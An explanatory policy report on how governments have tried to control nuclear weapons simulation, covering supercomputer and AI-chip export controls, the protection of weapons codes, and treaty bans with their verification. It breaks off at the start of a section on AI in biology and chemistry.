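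Officials based the new limits on which computers would soon be on sale. In August 2000, manufacturers expected a computer with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the administration set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that this method did not address the danger. An earlier study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. In his report to Congress, the president discussed 22 and did not explain how any of them would affect US security.

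Foreign supply contributed less than the industry claimed. GAO found in 1998 that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that US exporters could not name a tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival. China, India and Russia built their own computers, but they made few of them, and the quality was lower. India's Param series reached about 2,000 MTOPS, and American officials believed that Russia had never built a faster computer than that. The Param and both Chinese series also relied on American technology.

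India's machines still mattered to the argument because India had built them after being refused American ones. Cray applied to sell India a supercomputer in 1990, and officials reviewed the application for so long that the deal collapsed in 1993. By then India had developed its own supercomputer and was marketing it in competition with Cray. The US Chamber of Commerce called the case a "horror story". Supporters of controls replied that the refusal had delayed Indian work on nuclear weapons by several years and that no foreign company had taken the sale. Both arguments are plausible, because a refusal can delay the buyer and also push it to become a producer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much can be done during the delay.

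Clustering weakened the export controls the most. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that split a large calculation between them over a network. At a time when a single mass-market chip rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, twenty of them had a combined rating of about 70,000, two and a half times the limit the president had just announced, and none needed a licence. People had already built clusters that fast from readily available parts. One Indian computing centre was advertising its own cluster design while on the US list of organisations suspected of links to weapons programmes.

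GAO concluded in December 2000 that the export control system was "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking small ones into clusters. A Livermore analysis warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build because, without the manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. That slowed users down, but China and India had people who could do it.

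MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. A group of experts convened in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

### The case for selling

The Commerce Department accepted much of this evidence but drew a different lesson from it. It called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War". In 1998 it told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, that many military tasks ran well on hardware nobody could control, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's arms industry. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter, for example, with a Cray computer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

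Its main support was a 1995 Stanford University study, which had concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, burden the industry and become less and less effective. GAO criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed what other countries could do with them, because the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. But it had warned that clustering and easy upgrades would undermine the controls, and five years later GAO said that they had.

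Manufacturers argued that controls weakened the country they were meant to protect, because the armed forces increasingly bought commercial technology and companies funded the next generation of computers with sales of the current one. The Council on Competitiveness, a business group, put the losses from the controls that remained after 1993 at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. China was still a small market, though, and even in 2004 it bought only 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components.

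The Commerce Department's claim about choke points fits the Energy Department's finding that a newcomer could manage with personal computers. It fits China much less well, because China already had test data and could have used faster machines to learn more from them. The Defense Department also disagreed with the claim, listing fast computing as an important technology for developing weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and the manufacturers had a stronger argument that the controls could not last. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them and kept them only because the 1997 law required it.

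Reports from GAO, the Defense Science Board and the research centre CSIS all concluded around that time that MTOPS should be dropped, but they disagreed on what should replace it. The Defense Science Board thought controls on software would work better, while CSIS wanted to abolish the special controls on computers. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, adopted a more up-to-date measure of speed called adjusted peak performance, which counts trillions of more precise calculations per second.

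### From supercomputers to AI chips

The US government gradually paid more attention to who the buyer was. Companies need a licence to ship controlled goods to foreign organisations on its Entity List. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the list. It said the university had used American processors to build supercomputers believed to be used for nuclear explosive activities. A year later China took first place in the world ranking with a supercomputer that ran on Chinese-designed chips, much as India had built its own supercomputer after the Cray refusal. The department added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021.

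In October 2022 the department went further and restricted a whole class of chips for all buyers in China. The rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, which makes them useful in the large clusters that train AI models. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, then designed a version for China with slower connections that fell just outside the definition. The department rewrote the definition a year later to include it. A weakness of any published limit is that companies can see from it what they can still sell. The same weakness had shown up in the 1990s, when Chinese buyers reportedly upgraded computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS.

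In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers again and controlled certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

By then the biggest gap in the controls was remote access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. Controls on shipments to China did not apply because no chip crossed the Chinese border.

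### The rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out a new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in China already needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips. Now suppliers also need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to those companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

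Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

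If a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and has no other customers from the listed countries, the total is 7.9 million and the new control does not apply. If the company asks for 800, the total is 12.6 million and the data centre needs a licence, even though it bought the chips legally years ago. A licence is still required if the company rents 400 in Norway and 400 in Sweden from two centres that are linked and work as one.

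The rule counts the total number of chips, whereas the system of the 1990s rated each machine separately and missed clusters. It also still applies to a chip after its first sale, which might have caught the computers that reached Russia and China through distributors. But it still depends on what the seller knows. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a customer that wants to hide its owner can set up a company in a third country, just as a weapons laboratory could once order under an unfamiliar name.

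Under a second new requirement, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. No licence is needed if the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips, and that lawmakers are asking whether officials mishandled it. The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

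Public evidence suggests that large numbers of chips got past the earlier controls. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China. That is about a million chips if each one, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts. This is one firm's estimate, and smuggling is hard to measure, but even a tenth as many chips would be more than a hundred times the new threshold.

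The rule has already affected legitimate business. SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared. It also says Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and rent foreign chips mainly to run them. Training a large model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips, but a company can run copies of a finished model in many separate places, each below the threshold. A customer could split up thousands of independent simulations in the same way.

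The Bureau lists more effective weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of advanced AI, but the threshold is designed for AI models and is far too high to affect the kind of simulation the Energy Department studied in 1998. A country with good test data can now run those calculations on computers that are free of export controls. Large AI models need far more computing, and the chips for them are still scarce enough for controls to have some effect.

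It is too early to say how well this control works. Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable", so some operators may challenge them.

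## How were simulation codes and test data protected?

Test records and the codes built on them can matter more to a weapons programme than fast computers. They are also harder to guard, because an employee can copy a code onto a tape without having to ship a large machine.

### Weapons codes and test records

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which stay secret until an authorised Energy Department official releases them. People call these data "born classified" because no official has to decide to classify them. A programmer who puts weapon design data into a code therefore creates a classified code, even if nobody has marked it as one. Colleagues need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it.

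Classifiers at the laboratories work from written guides. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) counted more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. The group, chaired by the former Sandia director Albert Narath, wanted all existing classified codes to stay secret. It considered a new code classified if it met any one of four conditions:

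- it contains weapon design information;
- it has been calibrated against nuclear tests or other classified experiments;
- it contains classified data on materials;
- it uses, or refers to, special methods specific to weapons.

Under the second condition, a program can become secret without any change to its equations. For example, an open, general physics code written at a university might become secret once a laboratory has adjusted it to match a test.

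The group also explained why test data are easier to protect than most science. Skilled investigators elsewhere can eventually discover a fact of nature, so secrecy only delays them. The delay can be long if the measurement requires a nuclear explosion, and a test ban makes it longer. The group thought classification could not prevent a country from acquiring a first, simple weapon, but could make more advanced ones much slower and costlier to develop.

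It wanted to release information on 62 topics and tighten protection for 137 others, because guards and classifiers do a better job when they have less to protect. It also proposed that data should become Restricted Data only when the Energy Secretary designated them, but Congress did not adopt this.

### Software for civilian work

Most simulation software has no connection with weapons, and the rules for it depend on how specialised it is. Americans need the Energy Secretary's authorisation to help anyone abroad produce plutonium or enriched uranium, even indirectly, including when the help is unclassified software, advice or training. A standing authorisation covers much of this work in friendly countries, but an engineer training a Chinese reactor company's staff to use a reactor code would normally need specific approval.

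The Commerce Department licenses most other sensitive software. Its control list draws on lists that groups of supplier countries have agreed on, though each government makes its own licensing decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists mainly materials and equipment, along with software made specially for that equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group, also lists software specially designed to simulate missiles.

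These lists mostly don't cover general-purpose engineering software. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts public-domain programs and retail products that customers can install without much help. A company selling crash-simulation software to car makers would therefore rarely need a licence on nuclear grounds. It would need one if it knew the customer meant to use the software for nuclear explosives, but weapons engineers and car designers can have similar reasons for buying it.

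Some unclassified scientific codes are available only under licence. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, distributes programs that calculate how radiation passes through materials. People use these programs to design shielding and plan medical treatment. Applicants give their name, employer and intended use, and sign a licence that forbids them to pass the program on. The Nuclear Energy Agency in Paris runs a comparable service for its members. Users need no security clearance, so many more people can find errors in the codes. However, once the centre has distributed a program, it relies on users to follow the licence.

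### What a copy is worth

Suppose someone copies the braking-distance program, which assumes the grip of a dry road (μ = 0.8), and uses it on gravel, where μ might be 0.5. The program will still give about 12 metres for a stop from 50 km/h, but the car will need nearly 20. The copier could have learned from the original test log that all the stops were on dry roads, though an experienced driver might have guessed this without the log.

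Weapons codes contain many such numbers. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) explained that the codes are tailored to their users, necessarily incomplete, and full of empirical entries that hold only for particular designs. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon designed with foreign codes, which might even contain deliberate errors.

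Agnew's argument is persuasive about a finished weapon, but less so about what a country could learn from stolen codes. Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons, accepted that the codes could add to a country's background knowledge, depending on how much its scientists already knew. Chinese scientists could tell better than beginners which parts were useful because they had their own test results.

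A stolen copy of a code can also become more valuable with time, because its holder can hire better people, buy faster computers or run new experiments. The holder can also make further copies, as with the weights of an AI model. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never notice the theft, and even an owner who does can't be sure of recovering every copy. The first thief will still have the code, but keeping it classified limits the damage. Narath's group advised against declassifying information just because it had leaked, since other countries might still lack it or be unsure whether it was genuine.

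### The Cox report

These questions became front-page news in 1999. A House select committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, first investigated American satellites launched on Chinese rockets, then turned to the weapons laboratories. It released a report of nearly 900 pages on 25 May, and all five Republicans and four Democrats on the committee had approved the full classified version, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The committee said China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. Its *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) added that Chinese spies "almost certainly" still had access to the laboratories.

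The committee was less definite about codes. In an overview reprinted by the Acronym Institute, it judged that China could speed up its programme *if* it managed to steal test codes, computer models and data. Its recommendations, in the text published by the House Select Committee, refer to China "targeting" weapons codes. Elsewhere it listed three codes that China had acquired, but Panofsky pointed out that these were open reactor engineering codes, available worldwide.

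The committee also thought that stolen test data would reduce the computing power China needed. In the overview reproduced by CBS News, it estimated that assessing a new warhead without a test would take a three-dimensional simulation on a computer of at least 1 million MTOPS, about 140 times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in China. But it suggested that machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be enough to help China fit stolen designs to its missiles without further testing. American designers disagreed. According to Panofsky, they all thought that a weapon with a new nuclear design should not enter a stockpile untested.

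John Spratt, one of the Democrats who had approved the report, soon distanced himself from its boldest claim, that stolen secrets had put China's design information on a par with America's. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) quotes him as saying "it is a reach" to conclude this. Johnston and colleagues found that the public evidence for stolen warhead designs consisted mainly of one Chinese document, which referred to information about the W-88 submarine warhead. A man whose loyalties were unclear had brought it to the CIA.

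The critics had connections of their own, as Panofsky had advised the government on nuclear matters for decades and the assessment's editor, Michael May, had directed Livermore. They also acknowledged that the classified version might contain better evidence. The intelligence agencies concluded in their damage assessment that espionage had probably accelerated China's weapons programme. But a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah could not determine how much China had gained from spying, from open publications and conferences, and from its own research. The public evidence therefore supports a reasonable case that China obtained some secret warhead information, but there is very little to show that it obtained weapons codes.

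### The Wen Ho Lee case

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist, worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. Investigators first suspected him of giving China information about the W-88 warhead, but they never established that he had. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. The FBI then learned that he had moved classified codes to an unclassified computer system and copied them onto portable tapes. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh later described to Congress the steps this had required (Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Statement for the Record*).

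In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, none of which accused him of giving the material to another country. He spent nine months in jail without bail. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006) records that on 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, prosecutors dropped the rest, and the judge apologised to him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press.

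The investigation drew criticism from opposite directions. The FBI had relied almost completely on an Energy Department inquiry that started from the supposed W-88 leak, and it never asked how that leak related to the codes. Many people thought Lee's ancestry had made him a suspect. But he had admitted making unauthorized copies, and nobody could account for the tapes. Lee said he had thrown them away, but agents searched the county landfill and did not find them. In the Congressional Record (2001), a senator complains that even after the plea, the FBI had withheld information from Congress because it was still questioning Lee about the tapes.

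Better computer security would have made the copying harder. Panofsky supported stronger barriers between classified and unclassified networks, but he stressed that they remove opportunities and cannot stop a determined person with clearance from taking information out, even if only by memorising it. The Energy Department held more than 200 million pages of classified documents and had centralised its computer systems for efficiency, so an intruder at a single point could reach a great deal. Panofsky therefore thought it more important to choose trustworthy people and have fewer secrets.

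Suspicion of scientists can also do harm. The Federation of American Scientists recalls the case of Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s over suspected communist sympathies. He went on to lead China's missile programme. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that he had spied for China, and they worried that the Cox report would cast similar suspicion on Asian-born scientists whom American laboratories and companies needed.

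### Universities and open publication

A country can also learn from work that laboratories publish deliberately. Paine and McKinzie, two researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made this argument a year before the Cox report in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (1998). They objected to the Energy Department's new alliances with universities. The department had chosen five universities (Caltech, Stanford, Chicago, Illinois and Utah) from 48 initial proposals, and was paying each $20 million to $30 million over five years for large-scale simulation. It also gave the universities' researchers unprecedented access to the weapons laboratories' supercomputers.

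Four of the centres worked on civilian problems such as jet engines, exploding stars and accidental fires. Paine and McKinzie argued that this physics partly overlapped with weapons physics, and that Caltech's proposal, on how materials respond to strong shocks, described no application other than weapons. The department had told applicants that nuclear topics were neither the focus nor a requirement, but it wanted their work to stay relevant to its weapons computing programme.

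They also thought the laboratories now had two reasons to publish more, deterrence and quality control. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons technology at Los Alamos, wanted foreign scientists to see enough good work at conferences to respect what the laboratory held back. He had called the Nevada test site "the great arbiter of technical judgment", and with testing over, he wanted journals and their reviewers to take on part of that role. At a 1997 plasma physics meeting, people from weapons laboratories in several countries were already giving 60 per cent of the invited talks on laser fusion.

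The authors feared that other governments would learn from these papers and build similar facilities. They compared the policy with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread research reactors running on bomb-grade uranium abroad for peaceful purposes. The United States later spent years trying to undo that decision. The authors did not identify a country that had used the published work to improve a weapon, though such a case would be very hard for outsiders to find.

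Narath's group had already argued for openness. Fields close to weapons science, such as astrophysics, had grown enormously outside the laboratories, and the government could not afford to repeat that work in secret. Uncleared researchers could improve and check the methods used in weapons codes. Young scientists would also be more willing to make a career in weapons if they could publish and win recognition from their peers. As a safeguard, the group would keep secret the test data and the ways laboratories used them to check models.

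Keeping test data secret works best against countries that have never tested. China and Russia can combine published methods with their own secret test records. Paine and McKinzie's claims about improvements to existing arsenals were therefore better supported than their claims about new nuclear powers.

Events since 1998 mostly fit that distinction. Only North Korea has held a first nuclear test since then. It went on to hold five more, which suggests that it did not find open simulation research an adequate substitute for testing. China is building a laser fusion facility larger than Livermore's, much as predicted, though it might have done so anyway. The public record does not show whether American publications helped China with its newer warheads.

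Livermore's failed fusion forecast offers some support for the Energy Department's side, because outsiders could see the results and criticise the codes. The NNSA has continued the university alliances under a successor programme, so it evidently valued them.

The government also kept its general policy that fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed that policy in 2001, after the Cox report and the Lee case, according to the *Science and Security Resource Document* from AAU, an association of research universities. More recently, officials have focused on who American universities work with. ClearanceJobs reports that a US list updated in July 2026 names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran whose ties with these universities are subject to review. Reviewers can use such a list to question contracts and exchanges, but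 it does not affect the published papers that also worried Paine and McKinzie.

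## Can an agreement ban simulation, and could compliance be checked?

Export controls and secrecy are meant to stop other countries from simulating weapons. Governments have also discussed promising not to simulate them. In the test ban talks of 1994–1996, India wanted a treaty that would stop every country from replacing explosions with laboratory experiments and computer simulation, and the nuclear powers refused. In 2015 Iran accepted a ban on weapons simulation that applied only to Iran.

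### India's case for a wider ban

India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954 and entered the Geneva talks as a supporter of a test ban treaty. In 1993 it asked for an "effective and verifiable" ban, which implied it would not insist on covering experiments nobody could detect. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, traces how India's position hardened after May 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. That treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and India thought the extension let them keep their weapons for good.

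India pointed out that the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere had driven testing underground, and it did not want the new treaty to drive testing into laboratories. In August 1996 it warned that "advanced computer simulation using extensive data relating to previous explosive testing" would help produce a new generation of weapons. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests by then and India only one. A ban on explosions would stop both countries from testing, but of the two, only the United States would have many test results to calibrate its codes against. The US Energy Department's 1998 study of fast computers supports India on this point.

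Indonesia made the most direct proposal, which was for the treaty to cover "testing through super-computer simulation", according to Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks. India's own draft of June 1995 was narrower. It would have banned "any release of nuclear energy" in certain kinds of experiment, which would not have covered simulation because a calculation releases no nuclear energy. Australian, British and German diplomats ridiculed the draft because it would have allowed civilian nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed, and banned a type of fusion experiment that India wanted to pursue. India offered to revise the text, but no Western delegation accepted.

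Negotiators adopted Australia's wording, which banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". India wanted to drop the word "explosion" so that the ban would cover every kind of test, including simulation, according to the magazine Outlook India. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said the draft was "not a comprehensive test ban treaty". But deleting the word would still have left negotiators to decide when a calculation counts as a test.

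### Why the nuclear powers refused

The five nuclear powers held most of their discussions about the exceptions they wanted among themselves, under the heading "activities not prohibited". France said openly that it would need to acquire "simulation capabilities" to maintain its deterrent. A laboratory can use the same code to assess an old warhead and to study a new one, so a complete ban on simulation would have removed the method these countries planned to use to keep their weapons without testing. India did not see this as a drawback, because it hoped a wider ban would hasten the end of the five powers' arsenals.

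John Holum, who headed the US arms control agency, argued that maintaining existing designs was "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He expected a ban on explosions to halt several advanced weapon projects. The record since then only partly supports him. France has fielded two new warheads without exploding them, though they drew on devices it had tested.

Monitoring was also a problem. Mistry judges that even a ban on subcritical experiments would have required round-the-clock observation of test sites and research laboratories, at extreme expense and on terms most governments would not accept. India argued that the limits of monitoring should not decide what a treaty prohibits. This is reasonable, and the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspections. But if nobody can check compliance, a ban restrains governments that keep their word more than those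 that cheat.

By mid-1996 India was nearly alone in insisting that the treaty ban more than explosions. *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom* (Johnson, 1996) reported at the time that Indonesia and Egypt would accept a ban on explosions if the preamble mentioned the improvement of weapons. Thirteen countries then proposed a preamble saying that the treaty "should end" such improvement, but Britain, France and the United States rejected it. The final preamble recognises only that stopping explosions constrains the improvement of weapons, which describes an expected effect and does not prohibit improvement.

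India announced on 20 June 1996 that it would not sign the treaty. Eight days later, a new draft made India's ratification one of the 44 needed for entry into force, and this became India's strongest objection. Its UN ambassador complained of "implied coercion" (United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996)). India blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions.

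Simulation was therefore one of several grievances. Mistry also attributes much of the change in India's position to domestic politics, since India held an election in 1996 and then had a weak minority government. A wider ban might not have persuaded India to sign, though many countries that did sign also complained that the treaty did too little about tests without explosions. When India tested again in May 1998, it gained data for its own simulations and began to share the advantage it had complained about.

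### What can outsiders detect?

An underground nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the rock, which distant seismometers can record, and radioactive gas may escape. Twenty stations in the treaty's monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in October 2006, although the network was only 60 per cent complete. The head of the treaty's organisation gave these figures in a comment printed in Johnson's history.

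A country can hide part of the signal by exploding the device in a large underground chamber, so that less of the shock reaches the rock. NNSA researchers studied this in Nevada in September 2026 with seismometers, gas samplers and sensors for low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. Finding or digging such a chamber might itself attract attention, and even ordinary preparations can reveal a planned test. In December 1995 *The New York Times* reported that India seemed to be getting ready for one. India denied it and did not test that winter. Mistry lists the threat of sanctions among the reasons for not testing.

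Nothing comparable happens when somebody runs a weapons code. From outside, the computer uses electricity and gives off heat just as it would when forecasting the weather. The useful evidence is in programs, files, logs, notes and the staff's memories. A government can delete the files or move a copy to another building within hours.

Inspectors who got inside would still need weapons experience to recognise a weapons code, because some civilian software looks much like one. In a country with nuclear weapons, an inspector with that experience and permission to read the code could learn classified secrets.

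### Section T of the Iran deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Section T of an annex barred Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also restricted some specialised explosive and measuring equipment, though Iran could ask a commission of the deal's members to approve other uses for some of it. The ban on modelling had no such exception. It also had no expiry date, as Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* points out, whereas the main limits on Iran's nuclear activities were due to ease after 10 to 15 years.

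This ban was much easier to define than the one India wanted. Iran had already promised, as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had no arsenal to maintain and so no accepted reason to simulate a nuclear weapon. The ban therefore did not have to distinguish permitted maintenance from forbidden design.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was responsible for monitoring the deal. In September 2017 its head, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" for Section T. Iran had agreed in other sections to declare its activities or let inspectors see them, but he found no such commitment in Section T.

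Albright (2017) had raised the problem a month earlier in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, a memo he wrote with the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen. The IAEA's reports from January 2016 to March 2017 did not mention Section T. In June 2017 the agency added one general sentence saying that monitoring continued, but readers could not tell from it whether inspectors had visited any sites or had only read Iranian publications. Albright and Heinonen wanted Iran to declare the relevant sites and equipment, and inspectors to visit them, including those on military bases. They thought Iran was probably not meeting some of the conditions.

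The Brookings article, by a supporter of the deal who had confronted foreign governments over Iran's nuclear work, called such fears exaggerated. Because the ban was broad, any sign of weapons modelling would be a serious breach, and nobody would have to prove what Iran intended. Inspectors could then demand access, and if Iran refused, the UN could reimpose sanctions. Regular visits would be reassuring, but they would not prove that Iran was doing nothing elsewhere.

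In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Carnegie Endowment, 2017), Blanc added that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of its Section T work with its ordinary inspection powers. The situations it could not handle that way had not yet arisen. He expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and thought intelligence would be more reliable. He also opposed a detailed list of suspicious equipment, because Iran could then use equipment that fell just below its limits.

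Albright and Heinonen have the better argument about equipment, which inspectors can count and find again on their next visit. Their proposal would work less well for modelling. Iran could have declared its past modelling, but about its current work it could only have declared that it had no forbidden models, and inspectors would not have known where to look for hidden ones.

The replies have a different weakness, because inspectors cannot ask for access until somebody finds evidence. Blanc's figure of 90 to 95 per cent is a rough share of the agency's tasks, and the chance of discovering a secret modelling team could be far lower. A dispute over access could also last up to 24 days, which is more than enough time to wipe a disk, although traces of uranium are hard to remove from a building in that time.

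### Allegations and the end of monitoring

In September 2024, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright alleged in *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T* that Iranian scientists were doing forbidden modelling under academic cover. They surveyed several hundred scientific publications and selected 157 for close study. The allegation is based on open literature and does not establish that anyone simulated a weapon. They write that cover stories for modelling are "often difficult to assess or see through", which also makes an innocent explanation hard to rule out. The survey covered papers Iran had published, but a secret team would not have to publish anything.

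By then the deal was already failing. The United States had withdrawn in 2018, and later talks did not restore the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and UN sanctions returned later that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran and the United States signed a preliminary agreement that June. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, as reported in Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

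Iran has not agreed to that. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China both voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council. In November Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026)).

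Inspectors therefore cannot check Section T. Brookings and Blanc had counted on the threat of renewed sanctions to make Iran admit inspectors, but the UN has now reimposed those sanctions, so that threat is gone.

### The signs that remain

Outsiders can learn from a nuclear test that a weapons programme exists, when it reached an important stage and roughly how powerful the device was. If a country replaces tests with computation, others lose that information. They also lose a reason for reassurance, because the absence of a test is evidence against weapons development only if that development would probably have involved a test they could detect.

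Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country is developing an advanced weapon. If the work required a test, and sensors would detect nine tests in ten, detecting no test would cut the estimate to about 2 per cent. (The chance that the country is developing the weapon and its test is missed is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8) is 0.024.) If the country could do the same work on computers, and outsiders would notice only one such effort in ten, noticing nothing would cut the estimate only to about 18 per cent.

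Other evidence can partly make up for the loss of tests as a sign of weapons work. Materials are the most useful sign of a new nuclear power, because no computer can produce enriched uranium. This is why the dispute with Iran now centres on its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, which inspectors have been unable to account for since June 2025. Tests were never a dependable warning of a newcomer, since South Africa built six weapons without testing any. The loss of tests matters most for established nuclear powers, because they already have plenty of material and their stocks reveal little about whether they are working on a new design.

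Large facilities are also hard to hide. Satellite images revealed China's new fusion laser at Mianyang, although they cannot show how much of its work will concern weapons. Purchases of specialised equipment can still be evidence of weapons work, but computer purchases have become much weaker evidence now that ordinary machines are fast enough for many weapons calculations.

People may be the best source of information about the calculations. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Written records can be just as valuable, but they may surface late. Israel obtained an archive of Iranian weapons documents in 2018, about 15 years after the main work they described.

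Several weak signs together can replace a strong one. If the analyst had four independent sources, each with a 40 per cent chance of exposing the programme, all four would miss it only 13 per cent of the time. Hearing nothing from any of them would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, almost as far as the sensors did. But real sources are seldom independent. When Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed sites, the agency lost sight of the material, the buildings and the staff at once.

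## How far can AI replace experiments in biology and chemistry?

Weapons laboratories learned to work without full-scale tests, their decisive experiments, because governments gave them up. Biologists and chemists can still run most of their decisive experiments, so a prediction is worth using only if it is cheaper or quicker than the measurement and accurate enough to rely on.

"Replacing experiments" can mean that AI predicts a result, chooses which experiment to do next, or runs an automated laboratory in which robots do the work. AI fully replaces an experiment only when people act on its prediction without doing the experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) draws similar distinctions and calls a laboratory "self-driving" only if the system selects the experiments and interprets the results in a continuous loop. Researchers have demonstrated prediction, selection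 and automation, each within limits. They have skipped experiments in only a few well-measured areas, and there they usually skip one measurement in a longer chain.

### Protein structure and design

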